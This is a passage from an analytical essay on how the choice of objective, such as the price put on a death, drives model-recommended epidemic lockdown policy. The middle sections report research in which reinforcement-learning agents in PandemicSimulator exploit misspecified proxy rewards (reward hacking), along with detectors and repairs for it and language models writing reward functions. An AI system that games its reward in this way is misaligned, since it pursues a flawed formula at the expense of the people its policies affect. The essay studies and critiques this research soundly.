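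### Separating the two causes

To find out how much of a recommendation comes from the objective, a modeller can hold the objective fixed and vary the epidemic model, then hold the model fixed and vary the objective. Both ranges need to be realistic, because any input looks unimportant if it barely changes. The modeller should compare results by deaths and lost output rather than total cost, since a new objective also changes the units of the total. Varying both together is also useful, because an assumption about the disease may matter only near a price at which the policy switches.

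*Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* (Serra, al-Mosleh and colleagues, 2020) provides most of what such a test needs. Its model divides Germany into people under and over 60, limits intensive care to the available capacity and covers one year. The objective is the sum of a health cost, lost output and a social cost of distancing.

With the objective fixed, the best lockdown kept the same shape when the infection and recovery rates varied between their best and worst estimates, which correspond to an R₀ of roughly 1.5 to 3. It peaked around day 50 and again several months later. Adding an exposed stage to the disease did not change this pattern either. But when people in the model reacted strongly to full hospitals, the first peak disappeared, leaving only a later lockdown to prevent a second outbreak.

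They kept the epidemic fixed and varied the weight on health. That weight applies to intensive-care use rather than deaths, but the price it implies for a death can be calculated from their fatality figures.

| Weight on health | Implied price of a death over 60 | Output lost | Share of population that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 years of output | 14% | 0.36% |
| 1 | 78 years | 18% | 0.30% |
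| 5 | 390 years | 48% | 0.004% |

The weight therefore has a very large effect on deaths. At the highest weight, the best policy is a lockdown of nearly constant strictness for most of the year, so the claim in Serra and colleagues' abstract that long, broad lockdowns are "almost never optimal" depends on the weight. The usual American VSL corresponds to a weight of about 1.8, but they published no runs with weights between 1.35 and 5, so their results do not show which policy would be best at that weight.

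Serra and colleagues' robustness tests also use a lenient standard, because two lockdowns can have the same shape but very different death tolls. The paper does not report deaths for the runs with different infection rates, so its results do not show how much the death toll depends on the infection rate. They do show that the objective matters a great deal and that private caution can change the timing.

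In the Italian model of Pisaneschi and colleagues, the epidemic side has a larger visible effect. They fixed the weight on economic and social costs at 0.42 and varied only the share of people who comply with restrictions:

| Compliance | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | Elimination |
| 73% to 80% | Suppression before hospitals fill |
| 70% to 73% | Suppression with hospitals full for a time |
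| 66% to 70% | Mitigation, with hospitals increasingly overwhelmed |

The strictest lockdown, which covers 70% of people, leaves 19% of normal transmission at 80% compliance and 29% at 66%.

As described earlier, if compliance stays at 70%, reducing the weight on health relative to other costs by about 39% also moves the best policy from elimination to one that lets hospitals be overwhelmed. A 14-point error in compliance is therefore roughly as serious as a 39% error in that weight.

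Economists' sevenfold disagreement about the price of a death has about the same effect as four such errors in estimating compliance. If each further point of compliance had the same effect, estimates of compliance would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points to matter as much. By this measure, the objective adds more uncertainty to the Italian model than compliance does. A government can also correct its estimate of compliance by measuring it a few weeks into a lockdown, but data from the epidemic can't determine the right price of a death.

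## Objectives for AI systems that recommend epidemic policy

Reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, is another way to search for a policy. A program called an agent learns by trial and error in a simulated epidemic. Each simulated day, the agent receives data, chooses an action and gets a score, called the reward. Training repeats this many thousands of times and adjusts the agent towards actions that raise the total reward. The result is a feedback rule that turns each day's data into an action.

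The agent's reward is the negative of the sum the planner minimises, which is lost output plus the number of deaths times a price per death. Someone still has to choose that price, the shape of the costs, the time horizon and any limits.

### PandemicSimulator

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built PandemicSimulator to train agents that set restrictions during an epidemic. It follows 1,000 people hour by hour as they move between 300 homes, five offices, a school, shops, hair salons and a hospital with room for ten critical patients. The agent acts as the government, and each day it can tighten or loosen restrictions by one stage or leave them unchanged.

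| Stage | Cut in contacts | Largest gathering | Closed | Share of maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No limit | Nothing | 0% |
| 1 | None | 50 | Nothing | 12.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 25 | School, hair salons | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | None allowed | School, hair salons | 65% |
| 4 | 70% | None allowed | School, hair salons, offices, non-food shops | 100% |

From stage 1, sick people must also stay at home, and from stage 2 everyone wears a mask. The last column follows from the reward.

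The agent receives only test results and hospital numbers, not the true number of infections. The simulated government tests 30% of people with symptoms each day but only 2% of those without, so its figures lag behind the epidemic and understate it.

The reward for each day is

reward = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in stage|

where n is the number of critical patients and C is the hospital's capacity. The first term penalises patients beyond capacity, the second penalises restrictions and the third discourages frequent changes.

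This formula does not include deaths. A critical patient who dies leaves the count just as one who recovers does, and patients within capacity add no penalty. Like a planner with a hard limit on hospital use, the agent scores no better for keeping the tenth bed empty.

The weights still imply a value for some deaths. Each patient beyond capacity lowers the reward by 0.04 a day, the same as two-fifths of a day at stage 4 for the whole town. If such a patient stays in the count for a week and then dies, and stage 4 destroys 60% of output, like the lockdown in the model of Caulkins and colleagues, the death lowers the reward as much as the loss of 1,680 days, or 4.6 years, of one person's output. Alvarez and colleagues used 20 years, which is already far below the usual American value.

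The costs assigned to the stages are also questionable. Moving from stage 3 to stage 4 closes the offices and most of the shops, which probably does most of the economic damage, but it adds only 35% of the maximum cost. Kompella and colleagues describe their scale as arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to replace it with actual economic costs.

They also assume that no vaccine is on the way, which would normally call for a long horizon. But each training run lasts only 120 days, and the agent discounts the future by 1% a day. A patient turned away near the end of the run therefore counts about a third as much as one turned away at the start.

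Kompella and colleagues compared the trained agent with several fixed rules. The best rule moved to stage 4 once ten people were infected, stayed there for 30 days and then reopened, spending ten days at each intermediate stage. The agent did better on every measure they reported, and its policy also worked in a simulated town of 10,000. It switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, but it still performed well when it could act only every three days.

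This success is limited because nobody had designed the fixed rules to score well on this reward. Kompella and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They calibrated the simulator only roughly, using the timing of Sweden's first wave, and many of its contact rates were their best guesses.

### Two faulty rewards

An agent may raise its reward in ways its designers did not want, which is usually called reward hacking. The proxy reward is the formula the agent trains on, and the true reward is the score the designers care about.

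Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking by creating it deliberately. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four tasks, set in PandemicSimulator, a traffic simulator, a video game and a simulator of insulin treatment. They trained agents on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes, then scored the agents on both the proxy and the true reward.

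In the epidemic task, the true reward combined health, economic and political costs. One proxy included all three but gave too little weight to health. With this proxy, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew.

The other proxy left out political cost. With this proxy, the proxy reward rose as the networks grew, but the true reward dropped sharply beyond a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, meaning a sudden change in the kind of policy an agent follows. Across the four tasks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those falls came with a phase transition.

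The weight on health may still matter. The experiment compared larger networks with smaller ones under only one wrong weight, and a different wrong weight might have crossed a switching point.

The sudden change in this experiment came from a better search with the same objective, whereas the jumps in the planning models came from changing an input, such as the price of a death. A better search can also help, and would probably have corrected the misplaced switch in the results of Maciejowski and colleagues. Whether it helps depends on whether the objective includes everything that matters.

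The larger network's policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller network's, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues object that this policy is politically risky, because people may rebel against restrictions when they see few signs of illness.

Better information had a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues increased random testing, the agent's proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell slightly. A likely explanation is that more testing lets the agent detect and respond to an outbreak before the public notices.

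They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors measured how much an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted agent with a small network. For the epidemic task, they compared each of six problematic policies with each of seven acceptable ones, for 42 pairs. The best detector gave the problematic policy the higher warning score in 37 pairs and the worst in 19, slightly below chance. The detector that did best here was close to chance on one of the traffic tasks, so a government could not have known in advance which detector to trust.

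### Whether early restrictions were a failure

Without the political term, the larger network's policy looks like a success. It protected hospitals with fewer restrictions on average by acting early, which Farboodi and colleagues also recommend. New Zealand took early action much further.

The weights from PandemicSimulator give a sense of how large the political penalty would have to be. Suppose one government spends 20 days at stage 3 before anyone is seriously ill, then 100 days at stage 1. Another waits 20 days, spends 40 days at stage 4 and 60 at stage 2, and has three patients over hospital capacity for ten days. Including the penalties for changing stage, the first policy has a total penalty of 2.65 and the second 7.44. To reverse the ranking, each of the 20 early days would need an additional political penalty of 0.24, more than the penalty for two days at stage 4.

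These are invented histories, and Pan and colleagues used a different reward, so the figure is not evidence about their agents. But it shows what someone has to believe to call early restrictions a failure. Pan and colleagues support the political term with one citation on the risk of unrest, which does not establish how large that term should be.

An objective might include a political cost for several reasons. People who see no illness may ignore the rules, but that is a reason to lower the compliance rate in the epidemic model, where it would affect infections directly. Ministers may fear losing votes, but many citizens would not want an adviser to count that. The best reason is that being confined without an evident danger is a burden, and people are entitled to an explanation they can check. This would justify some penalty on early restrictions, though the penalty could be smaller if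 the government published its test results and explained how quickly infections grow.

Later papers describe the policy less favourably. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) says that an agent trained without the political term "keeps high lockdown restrictions even at low infection rates". This suggests a long lockdown rather than an early one that keeps average restrictions low.

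Part of the difference may be wording, since an early lockdown also means strict rules while infections are low. But the papers also trained different agents. The 2025 experiments largely reuse the code and settings from *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), who started their agents from an imitation of past policies. They also tuned the training so that the agents would fully optimise the proxy and reward hacking would occur. The same omission may therefore have led to a short early lockdown in one set of experiments and a long one in another. Of the two, only the long lockdown is clearly bad for the economy as well as for politicians.

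The papers also differ on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse, so an agent that protects the patient's health at great expense fails by the first paper's measure and succeeds by the second's. These experiments can show that an agent trained on one formula scores badly on another, but someone still has to justify calling one of the formulas "true".

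### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who cannot write down everything they care about can still keep the agent close to behaviour they already accept. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when this helps, starting with a trusted "base policy" and assuming that the proxy and true rewards are correlated in the situations it usually reaches. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy did.

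Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in true reward over the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how much the situations under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. χ² grows very quickly when the new policy reaches situations that are rare under the base policy. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that the base policy reaches 0.1% of the time, χ² is at least 9.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward must then rise by about 1.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

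Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for unfamiliar situations from the proxy reward during training. Developers of language models commonly use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities that the model and a trusted model assign to the same responses. Comparing actions this way is less useful in an epidemic, because small differences in a government's daily actions can lead to very different numbers of infections a month later.

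For the pandemic task, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and real government strategies. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher rewards are better, so −2.65 is the best result.

| How the agent was trained | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, with no further training | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward alone | −29.57 |
| Proxy reward, with the best penalty on unfamiliar actions | −12.20 |
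| Proxy reward, with the best penalty on unfamiliar situations | −10.24 |
| True reward | −2.65 |

The penalty on unfamiliar situations prevented the collapse, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Choosing the best penalty also required knowing the true reward, which a government would not know. This was less of a problem for one version based on χ², because the agent did better than the base policy at six of the seven penalty strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. With another version, the agent did no better under weak penalties than with no penalty.

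The method penalizes unfamiliar situations whether they are harmful or beneficial. If the trusted examples come from governments that locked down late, the penalty will discourage an agent from detecting an outbreak early and ending it, because this leads to situations those governments rarely saw. This caution makes sense if the proxy probably omits something important. In early 2020, however, it would have kept the agent close to what governments had already done, when the best policy may have been one that few of them had tried.

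### Learning the missing cost from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to repair the proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a correction to the original reward formula. They train an agent on the current reward, simulate epidemics under that agent and under a reference policy, and have a judge choose the better outcome in each pair. They then adjust the correction to match the judge's choices and repeat.

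The adjustment is designed to make small changes to the original reward and to leave it unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method generally lowers the score of the worse outcome instead of raising the score of the better one. If it raised the better score, the agent could learn to copy the reference policy merely because it was better than a very bad alternative.

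On the pandemic task, policies trained on the repaired reward outperformed the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. It also worked when the original reward penalised everything it should have but gave critical cases only a twentieth of the correct weight. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as one based on real government strategies.

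The computer calculated the answers about these epidemics from the true reward, with some random error, and no human judged any of them. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover a known formula, but not whether people would agree on one.

The simulated judge was probably far more reliable than a person would be. It preferred the worse of two outcomes with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the difference in their true rewards, so a difference of seven points led to an error about once in 1,100 comparisons. In the earlier experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy trained on the proxy alone scored 17 points below the base policy, although discounting makes the differences smaller here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier answers only in a toy problem about watering tomatoes, where doubling the noise reduced performance.

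Each round on the pandemic task took 79 simulated epidemics from each of two policies and compared every epidemic from one policy with every epidemic from the other, making 6,241 comparisons. A person who spent a minute on each comparison would need 104 hours to complete one round. Ranking the 158 epidemics instead would take less time, but each one covers 192 days of illness and restrictions, which is a lot to assess in a minute.

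Real judges would also disagree about values. A judge who uses QALYs and one who uses a single VSL could rank the same two epidemics differently without either making a mistake. If the method treated their disagreement as noise, it would produce one reward with a compromise price that neither judge chose. Near a switching point, that price could still lead to an extreme policy.

The comparisons have one advantage over asking people what they think of early lockdowns in general, because each judge sees the whole epidemic, including whether the early restrictions prevented a worse lockdown later. Someone who dislikes restrictions when hospitals are empty might accept them after seeing what happens without them.

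### Leaving the weights open

Designers who fix the weights in a reward have to settle the trade-off before they know what policies are available. Pan and colleagues suggest training agents against a range of rewards, which could make the agents less likely to exploit the flaws of any single reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning measures each harm separately and returns a set of policies, so ministers could see the expected deaths, lost output and days of restriction under each policy before choosing.

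In PandemicSimulator, the simplest approach would be to train an agent for each of many pairs of weights, instead of using only 0.4 and 0.1. But fixed weights would still miss any compromise where the efficiency frontier curves inward, so the designers would also have to try capping individual penalties.

A set of policies also makes some mistakes easier to notice. If every policy that protects the hospitals starts restrictions before anyone is seriously ill, ministers can ask whether the public would accept that. The designers would still have to report the timing of the restrictions, because an average over the whole epidemic would not show it.

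### When a language model writes the reward

Officials can also ask a language model to write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3 in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. In one condition, they gave the model a description of the pandemic task and the available data but did not say what the policy should achieve, so the model had to supply its own objective.

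They compared the resulting formula with two target rewards. One balances restrictions against infections. The other gives higher scores to strict, steady restrictions even when infections are low, and appears to be the proxy that earlier papers treated as faulty. For each target, they ranked 500 simulated epidemics by the model's formula and by the target, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

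With no stated objective, Gemini 3's ranking of the epidemics bore almost no relation to that of the target, which balanced restrictions against infections. Gemini 3 did not write a reward that ranked the epidemics similarly even when it was given a detailed description of the target by another language model that had read the target's code.

The model did better at the strict and steady target. When given a description like one a careful official might write, it produced a formula that scored 0.68, meaning the formula agreed with the target on 84% of pairs. This target may be easier because it mostly pushes in one direction. Balancing infections against restrictions depends on their relative weight, which a verbal description can leave unclear even when it mentions both.

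To improve on direct requests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two steps. First, two copies of the language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, decide in conversation which outcomes to measure. The system then generates summaries of possible epidemics and asks which of two is better. For example, one might have few critical patients under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more critical patients under looser rules. The system uses the answers to calculate a weight for each outcome.

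With the same careful description and a language model answering the questions, this approach scored 0.74 on the strict and steady target, which is equivalent to agreement on 87% of pairs. With the more detailed description, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a direct request. It also outperformed direct requests in most of the other tests, including those on insulin and traffic.

Asking about specific trade-offs is a sensible way to set the relative weights of outcomes, and officials could answer the questions themselves. But some of the hypothetical epidemics in the questions may be impossible, such as one with no restrictions and almost no infections in the middle of an outbreak. The conversation also keeps only outcomes that the available data can measure. In PandemicSimulator, these include critical cases and the stage of restriction, but not an older person's loneliness or a child's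 lost schooling, so no choice of weights can account for those harms.

A high score on these tests does not show that the reward is safe to optimise. Agents generated the 500 epidemics while training on the target reward, so the epidemics may include few of the strange policies that an agent would find by exploiting a faulty formula. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the rewards the language model wrote, partly because of the resources that training requires.

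The test with no stated objective also reveals little about the model's own objective. Poor agreement with one target rules out that target, but many other formulas would agree with it just as poorly. Reading the code would show the weights the model chose in that run. However, the researchers ran each condition only three times, and a model that writes a new formula on each run may have no stable objective to find.

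An official who asks a chatbot whether to lock down has even less information about its objective, because the model gives advice without writing a reward. Its advice still implies a ranking of outcomes, which may not match the formula it would write if asked for one. The official would have to infer that ranking from the model's choices, for instance by asking it to choose between pairs of policies with stated deaths and costs, and finding the cost per death averted at which its answer changes.

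## Testing an objective before acting on its advice

If an adviser uses a written formula, an official can start by using it to score a few imagined days by hand. This takes minutes, needs no solver, and can reveal that the formula rewards something nobody wants.

*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) uses a formula with this kind of problem. Its program chooses restrictions to keep new infections near a target, set at 5,000 a day in the main simulations. Each day's penalty includes 0.00026 for every infection above or below the target, plus 0.15 for a full lockdown. Taken literally, the formula therefore penalizes ending the epidemic, since a day with no infections and no restrictions has a penalty of 1.3, almost nine times the penalty for a day of full lockdown with infections on target.

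This does little harm in the paper, which is about the effect of poor data and can represent elimination by setting the target to zero. But a health ministry that copied the formula could end up lifting restrictions to bring infections back up. Penalising only infections above the target would fix this.

### Varying the price, the horizon and the aim

The next step is to find the best policy at many prices of a death and several horizons, then plot the resulting deaths and lost output. The range of prices should be as wide as the actual disagreement about them. For Britain, ten prices could cover £200,000 to £2 million, each about 29% higher than the last. If deaths jump between two neighbouring prices, halving the gap between those prices four times locates the jump to within 2%.

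Cianfanelli and colleagues made two plots of this kind, one varying the price with an 18-month horizon and the other varying the horizon with the price fixed. Each showed a jump between suppression and mitigation. Total cost changes smoothly, so a plot of it alone would not have shown the jumps. A jump matters most when it occurs at a price or horizon that people involved in the decision defend.

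Modellers can also vary the price they put on health when they analyse past lockdowns. Tildesley et al. (2022), in *Optimal health and economic impact*, considered how much society is willing to pay for better health when they searched for the best timing of short lockdowns in England in 2020 and the best way out of the January 2021 lockdown.

Varying the price tests only the weights in a formula, but people may also disagree about what the formula should count. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* compares three aims for controlling foot-and-mouth disease in cattle and sheep. A government that wants the shortest outbreak will probably prefer severe culling, while one that wants to cull as few animals as possible may prefer mass vaccination. The third aim is to minimise cost, counting £1,000 for each cow culled, £100 for each sheep culled and £20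 for each vaccination.

*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* warns that a different objective can significantly change the recommendation, and suggests that all stakeholders should ideally help set it. *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions* (Marsot, Rautureau and colleagues, 2014) compared seven strategies in France using separate measures of harm for the government, the food industry and public opinion. Before anyone combines the concerns of parents, employers and hospitals into one total, a similar comparison for a lockdown could show whether these groups would choose different policies.

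### Checking the minimum costs against each other

Raising the price of a death makes no policy cheaper, so the minimum total cost can never fall. A stricter version of this check needs only the published results. If the price rises from p₁ to p₂, then

(p₂ − p₁) × deaths at p₂ ≤ rise in minimum cost ≤ (p₂ − p₁) × deaths at p₁

with deaths and costs both per head. If the rise were larger than the upper limit, keeping the old policy would be cheaper than adopting the new one. If it were smaller than the lower limit, the new policy would already have been cheaper at the old price.

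The table applies the check to the three British runs by Maciejowski and colleagues.

| Change in the price of a death | Smallest possible rise per head | Published change | Largest possible rise per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| £850,000 to £870,000 | £12 | −£238 | £81 |
| £870,000 to £2 million | £617 | £644 | £696 |

The first pair fails, which exposes the misplaced switch described earlier. The second pair passes.

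Similar checks work for other inputs. Lengthening the horizon cannot lower the minimum cost if every day's cost is zero or more and the objective has no terminal value. Tightening a limit also cannot lower the minimum cost.

An official can also use this logic to test an AI adviser whose formula nobody can read. If the adviser prefers the policy with fewer deaths when told to value preventing a death at £1 million, it should still prefer that policy at £2 million, as long as nothing else has changed. If it switches to the policy with more deaths, it is not applying the value consistently.

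Passing these checks does not prove that the solver found the best policy. If it missed long lockdowns at every price, its results could all be wrong and still be consistent with each other.

### Restarting the search

To catch that error, the modeller can start the solver from several very different schedules, such as no restrictions, the strictest lockdown throughout, and a long lockdown followed by gradual easing. The modeller can also work through the prices from lowest to highest, starting each search from the previous answer, and then repeat from highest to lowest. If two searches at the same price end with different total costs, the answer with the higher total is wrong, and the other may be wrong too.

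These errors are hard to rule out because the best schedule must meet Pontryagin's condition, but other schedules can meet it too. In many economic problems, further conditions on the shape of the costs guarantee that a schedule meeting it is the best. Calvia and colleagues explain that this guarantee fails in epidemic models because new infections depend on the product of the susceptible and infected shares, which makes the problem non-convex.

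They propose dynamic programming instead. This method finds the least remaining cost, V, from every possible state of the epidemic, and not just from the states along one schedule. In a version with daily steps,

V(today's state) = lowest value of [today's cost + discounted V(tomorrow's state)]

where the planner compares every lockdown available today. A policy that achieves this minimum in every state is the best overall, whether or not the problem is convex.

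Calvia and colleagues applied the continuous-time version to Alvarez and colleagues' lockdown model. They proved that V is continuous and is the only valid solution of its equation. They could not prove that V is smooth everywhere, so they could not rule out sudden changes in the best lockdown as the epidemic develops. They also knew of no numerical method suited to the problem.

A modeller can still use an approximate version to look for errors, by estimating V on a grid of states, simulating the policy it implies and adding up that policy's cost. If the cost is below the minimum the solver reported, the solver did not find the true minimum. A higher cost is inconclusive, because the grid may have been too coarse.

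The grid also quickly becomes unmanageable. With 100 values for each variable, an SIR model has 10,000 combinations. The model of Maciejowski and colleagues, which adds an exposed stage, has a million, and an SIR model with three age groups has a trillion. For large models, restarting the solver is usually the only practical test.

### Looking for rivals to the best policy

The true optimum may be only slightly better than a completely different policy. To check, the modeller can allow total costs up to, say, 5% above the minimum, then search within that limit for the policy with the fewest deaths and the one with the most.

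The two British policies on either side of the switch illustrate a bad result. At any price between £709,000 and £851,000 per death, each costs at most 5% more than the other, so the search would list policies with death tolls at least as far apart as 41,000 and 272,000. At £2 million per death, the lenient policy costs 73% more than the strict one, so the search would not list it.

When the list contains very different policies, ministers have good reason to consider things that the objective leaves out, such as whether they can reverse a decision. A government cannot undo 200,000 deaths, but it can end a lockdown after a month if new evidence makes the policy look mistaken. It would still not recover that month's losses.

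### Softening the hard limits

A modeller can test a hard limit by replacing it with a penalty for exceeding it, then halving and doubling the penalty. If the policy changes greatly or far exceeds the old limit, the modeller needs evidence of how much harm exceeding the limit would do.

It is worth checking first that the limit is achievable. Angulo, Castaños and colleagues (2021), in *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks*, derive a simple formula for this. Suppose that almost everyone is susceptible and the strictest lockdown reduces the reproduction number to R_c. A ceiling M on the infected share is achievable if R_c is at most one, or if

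1 − (1 + ln R_c)/R_c ≤ M

With a ceiling of 10%, R_c can be as high as 1.71. If R₀ is 3, the strictest lockdown must therefore be able to prevent at least 43% of transmission. With a ceiling of 1%, it must be able to prevent 61%.

Their objective is to end restrictions as soon as possible while keeping infections below the ceiling. The resulting policy resembles the one that Miclo and colleagues found, but it adds a "final push", a short return to the strictest lockdown just before restrictions end for good. The final push appears because the objective depends only on the date of the last restriction, so stricter rules before then carry no penalty. Miclo and colleagues' objective penalizes every unit of transmission prevented, and their policy has no final push. A government that sees this step in a recommendation should ask whether ending restrictions a few days sooner is worth another full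 lockdown.

### Starting at the wrong time

No government can start a lockdown on exactly the day a model recommends, so the modeller should rerun the policy with the start date moved by a week or more in each direction.

In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) tested the objective of making the peak as low as possible when a planner can restrict contact for only 28 days. They prove that the best policy holds infections level for part of the 28 days and then stops all transmission for the rest. No government could do this precisely, but one well-chosen level of restriction for the whole period works almost as well. In their example, where R₀ is 3 and an infection lasts two weeks, both policies reduce the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. A complete lockdown for 28 days is slightly worse but keeps the peak well below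 20%.

All three policies depend on good timing. The table shows a calculation from the paper's equations for the complete lockdown.

| Start of a complete 28-day lockdown | Peak share infected |
|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30% |
| One week too early | 23% |
| At the best time | 16% |
| One week too late | 26% |

In this case, a week's delay loses about two-thirds of the benefit. Morris and colleagues write that such a delay leaves the peak "barely reduced", which is a little strong here.

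Starting too early is also a better mistake than it looks from the table, because the peak then comes in a second wave, which gives hospitals time to prepare and the government time to act again. After a late start, infections peak as the lockdown begins, which leaves no time for either.

Morris and colleagues conclude that "naive optimization is dangerous", but much of the danger in their model comes from the objective. The objective counts only the peak of infections, and restrictions can last only 28 days, so the best plan is to wait until infections are high and rising fast. Replacing the 28-day limit with a penalty for each day of lockdown, and adding a penalty for deaths, might remove the reason to wait.

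Morris and colleagues also tried adding a mild restriction that prevents 25% of transmission throughout the epidemic. It slows the growth of infections, which makes the timing of the short lockdown less critical. On its own, it reduces the peak to about 20%, lower than with a complete lockdown that is a week early or late. However, 112 days of the mild restriction are equivalent to 28 days of complete shutdown, and the epidemic may last much longer. They did not put a cost on restrictions, so their results cannot show which policy is cheaper.

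In *Disease-dependent interaction policies to support health and economic outcomes*, Li, Shivam and colleagues (2021) tested a longer delay. They calculated the best schedule for an outbreak that was 30 days old, then started it on day 60. They compared this with a feedback rule, which locks down or releases susceptible people based on how many people are infected and how many have recovered. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people.

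| Reduction in infected people's contacts | Schedule, on time | Schedule, 30 days late | Feedback rule, on time | Feedback rule, 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 600 | 720 | 620 | 620 |
| 50% | 250 | 510 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

When isolation cuts infected people's contacts by half, the delay doubles deaths under the schedule. It also raises the share of people working from 67% to 84%, because the schedule releases people from lockdown too early. A mistake about the date therefore has much the same effect as a lower price on deaths. When isolation cuts contacts by 75%, it controls the epidemic almost by itself, and timing hardly matters.

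The feedback rule does not use the date, so the delay barely affects it. In the middle case, it keeps 62% of people working, compared with 67% under a perfectly timed schedule. But the comparison favors the rule, because Li and colleagues gave it exact, current counts of infected and recovered people.

### Spoiling the data

Real governments receive late and incomplete case counts. In their most realistic COVID-19 simulations, Beregi and Parag assume that authorities learn of about 30% of infections, on average ten and a half days late. At each review, their program estimates the reproduction number from these reports. It then simulates the next couple of weeks under no restrictions, under social distancing and under full lockdown, and picks the option with the lowest expected penalty.

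With perfect data, the program keeps infections close to the target. With realistic data, infections reach about five times the target if the government reviews its policy weekly, and about ten times if it reviews fortnightly. The program imposes each level of restriction for a similar share of the time with both kinds of data, so the problem is mostly timing. In the same test for Ebola, which spreads more slowly, infections reach only three times the target with weekly reviews and four times with fortnightly ones.

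Beregi and Parag also tested two simpler policies. One imposes a lockdown when reported cases reach 2,500 a day and lifts it when they fall to 1,500. The other alternates 45 days of lockdown with nine days without restrictions, regardless of the data. The program generally controlled infections better than the threshold rule, at a lower cost.

When the reporting delay was nearly the same for every case, the fixed timetable began to do better than the program at an average delay of between ten and a half days and two weeks. Variable delays did less harm because some reports still arrived quickly. Beregi and Parag cite estimated delays of nine to 12 days for Italy, so a real government could come close to the point where ignoring the data works better.

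The timetable has a serious weakness, however, because Beregi and Parag chose its dates knowing how contagious the virus was, which a government facing a new disease would not know. When they raised R₀ from 3.5 to 4.5 to represent a new variant, the program adapted, as a fixed timetable cannot, and kept control. Their tests may also understate what feedback can achieve, because they fed the program raw reports, whereas epidemiologists often try to correct for delays and missing cases.

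Past outbreaks provide a stricter test. *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* revisits the foot-and-mouth outbreaks of 2001 in Britain and 2010 in Japan. It ranks the control strategies using only what was known at each stage, then compares these rankings with ones based on estimates from the end of the outbreak. Modellers could test a lockdown model the same way, using the data available in each week of spring 2020. If its advice would have reversed every fortnight as new figures arrived, ministers should not expect steadier advice from it in the next epidemic.

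Planners can allow for errors by assuming that the epidemic is more serious than their estimates suggest. *Control of SIR Epidemics* (She, Xin and colleagues, 2024) considers a planner who isolates infected people to keep infections below a ceiling. Errors in the data or in the estimated infection rate can cause infections to exceed the ceiling under the optimal policy. The paper's alternative policy adds a safety margin based on how large the errors could be. This keeps infections below the ceiling but requires more isolation. Angulo and colleagues report that their own policy, which sets restrictions from the current state of the epidemic, still works with uncertain inputs and undetected infections. It is safest to test any such policy with the errors and delays expected in the country that will use it.

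### Simple rules as a yardstick

Another way to check the solver is to compare its solution with a simple rule in the same model. If the solution scores worse on the objective than the simple rule, the solver has failed to find the optimum.

Cianfanelli and colleagues studied one such rule, which holds the number of infected people at a target until the population reaches herd immunity. The modeller chooses only the target, rather than a lockdown level for every day.

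Over long horizons, this rule cost almost as little as the computed optimum across the prices they tested. They also derived a lower bound on the cost of any policy that ends the lockdown through herd immunity. The minimum cost of such policies must therefore lie between this bound and the cost of the rule. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same solver, which could both be wrong in the same way.

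Simple policies are not always robust. Holding one level of restriction for 28 days is simple and nearly optimal, but it fails badly if it starts a week late. Cianfanelli and colleagues assume that the government always knows how many people are infected and can adjust the lockdown at once. The rule would need the same tests as any other policy if reports were ten days old.

### The cost of using the wrong price

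These tests can show how much would be lost if the government chose the wrong price for a death, but they cannot determine the right one. Regret measures that loss as the extra cost of a policy compared with the best one available, judged at the price that turns out to be right. It is a common tool for decisions under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes.

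The table sets out the regret for the lenient British policy, with 272,000 deaths, and the strict one, with 41,000.

| Right price of a death | Regret per head from the lenient policy | Regret per head from the strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | £0 | £1,800 |
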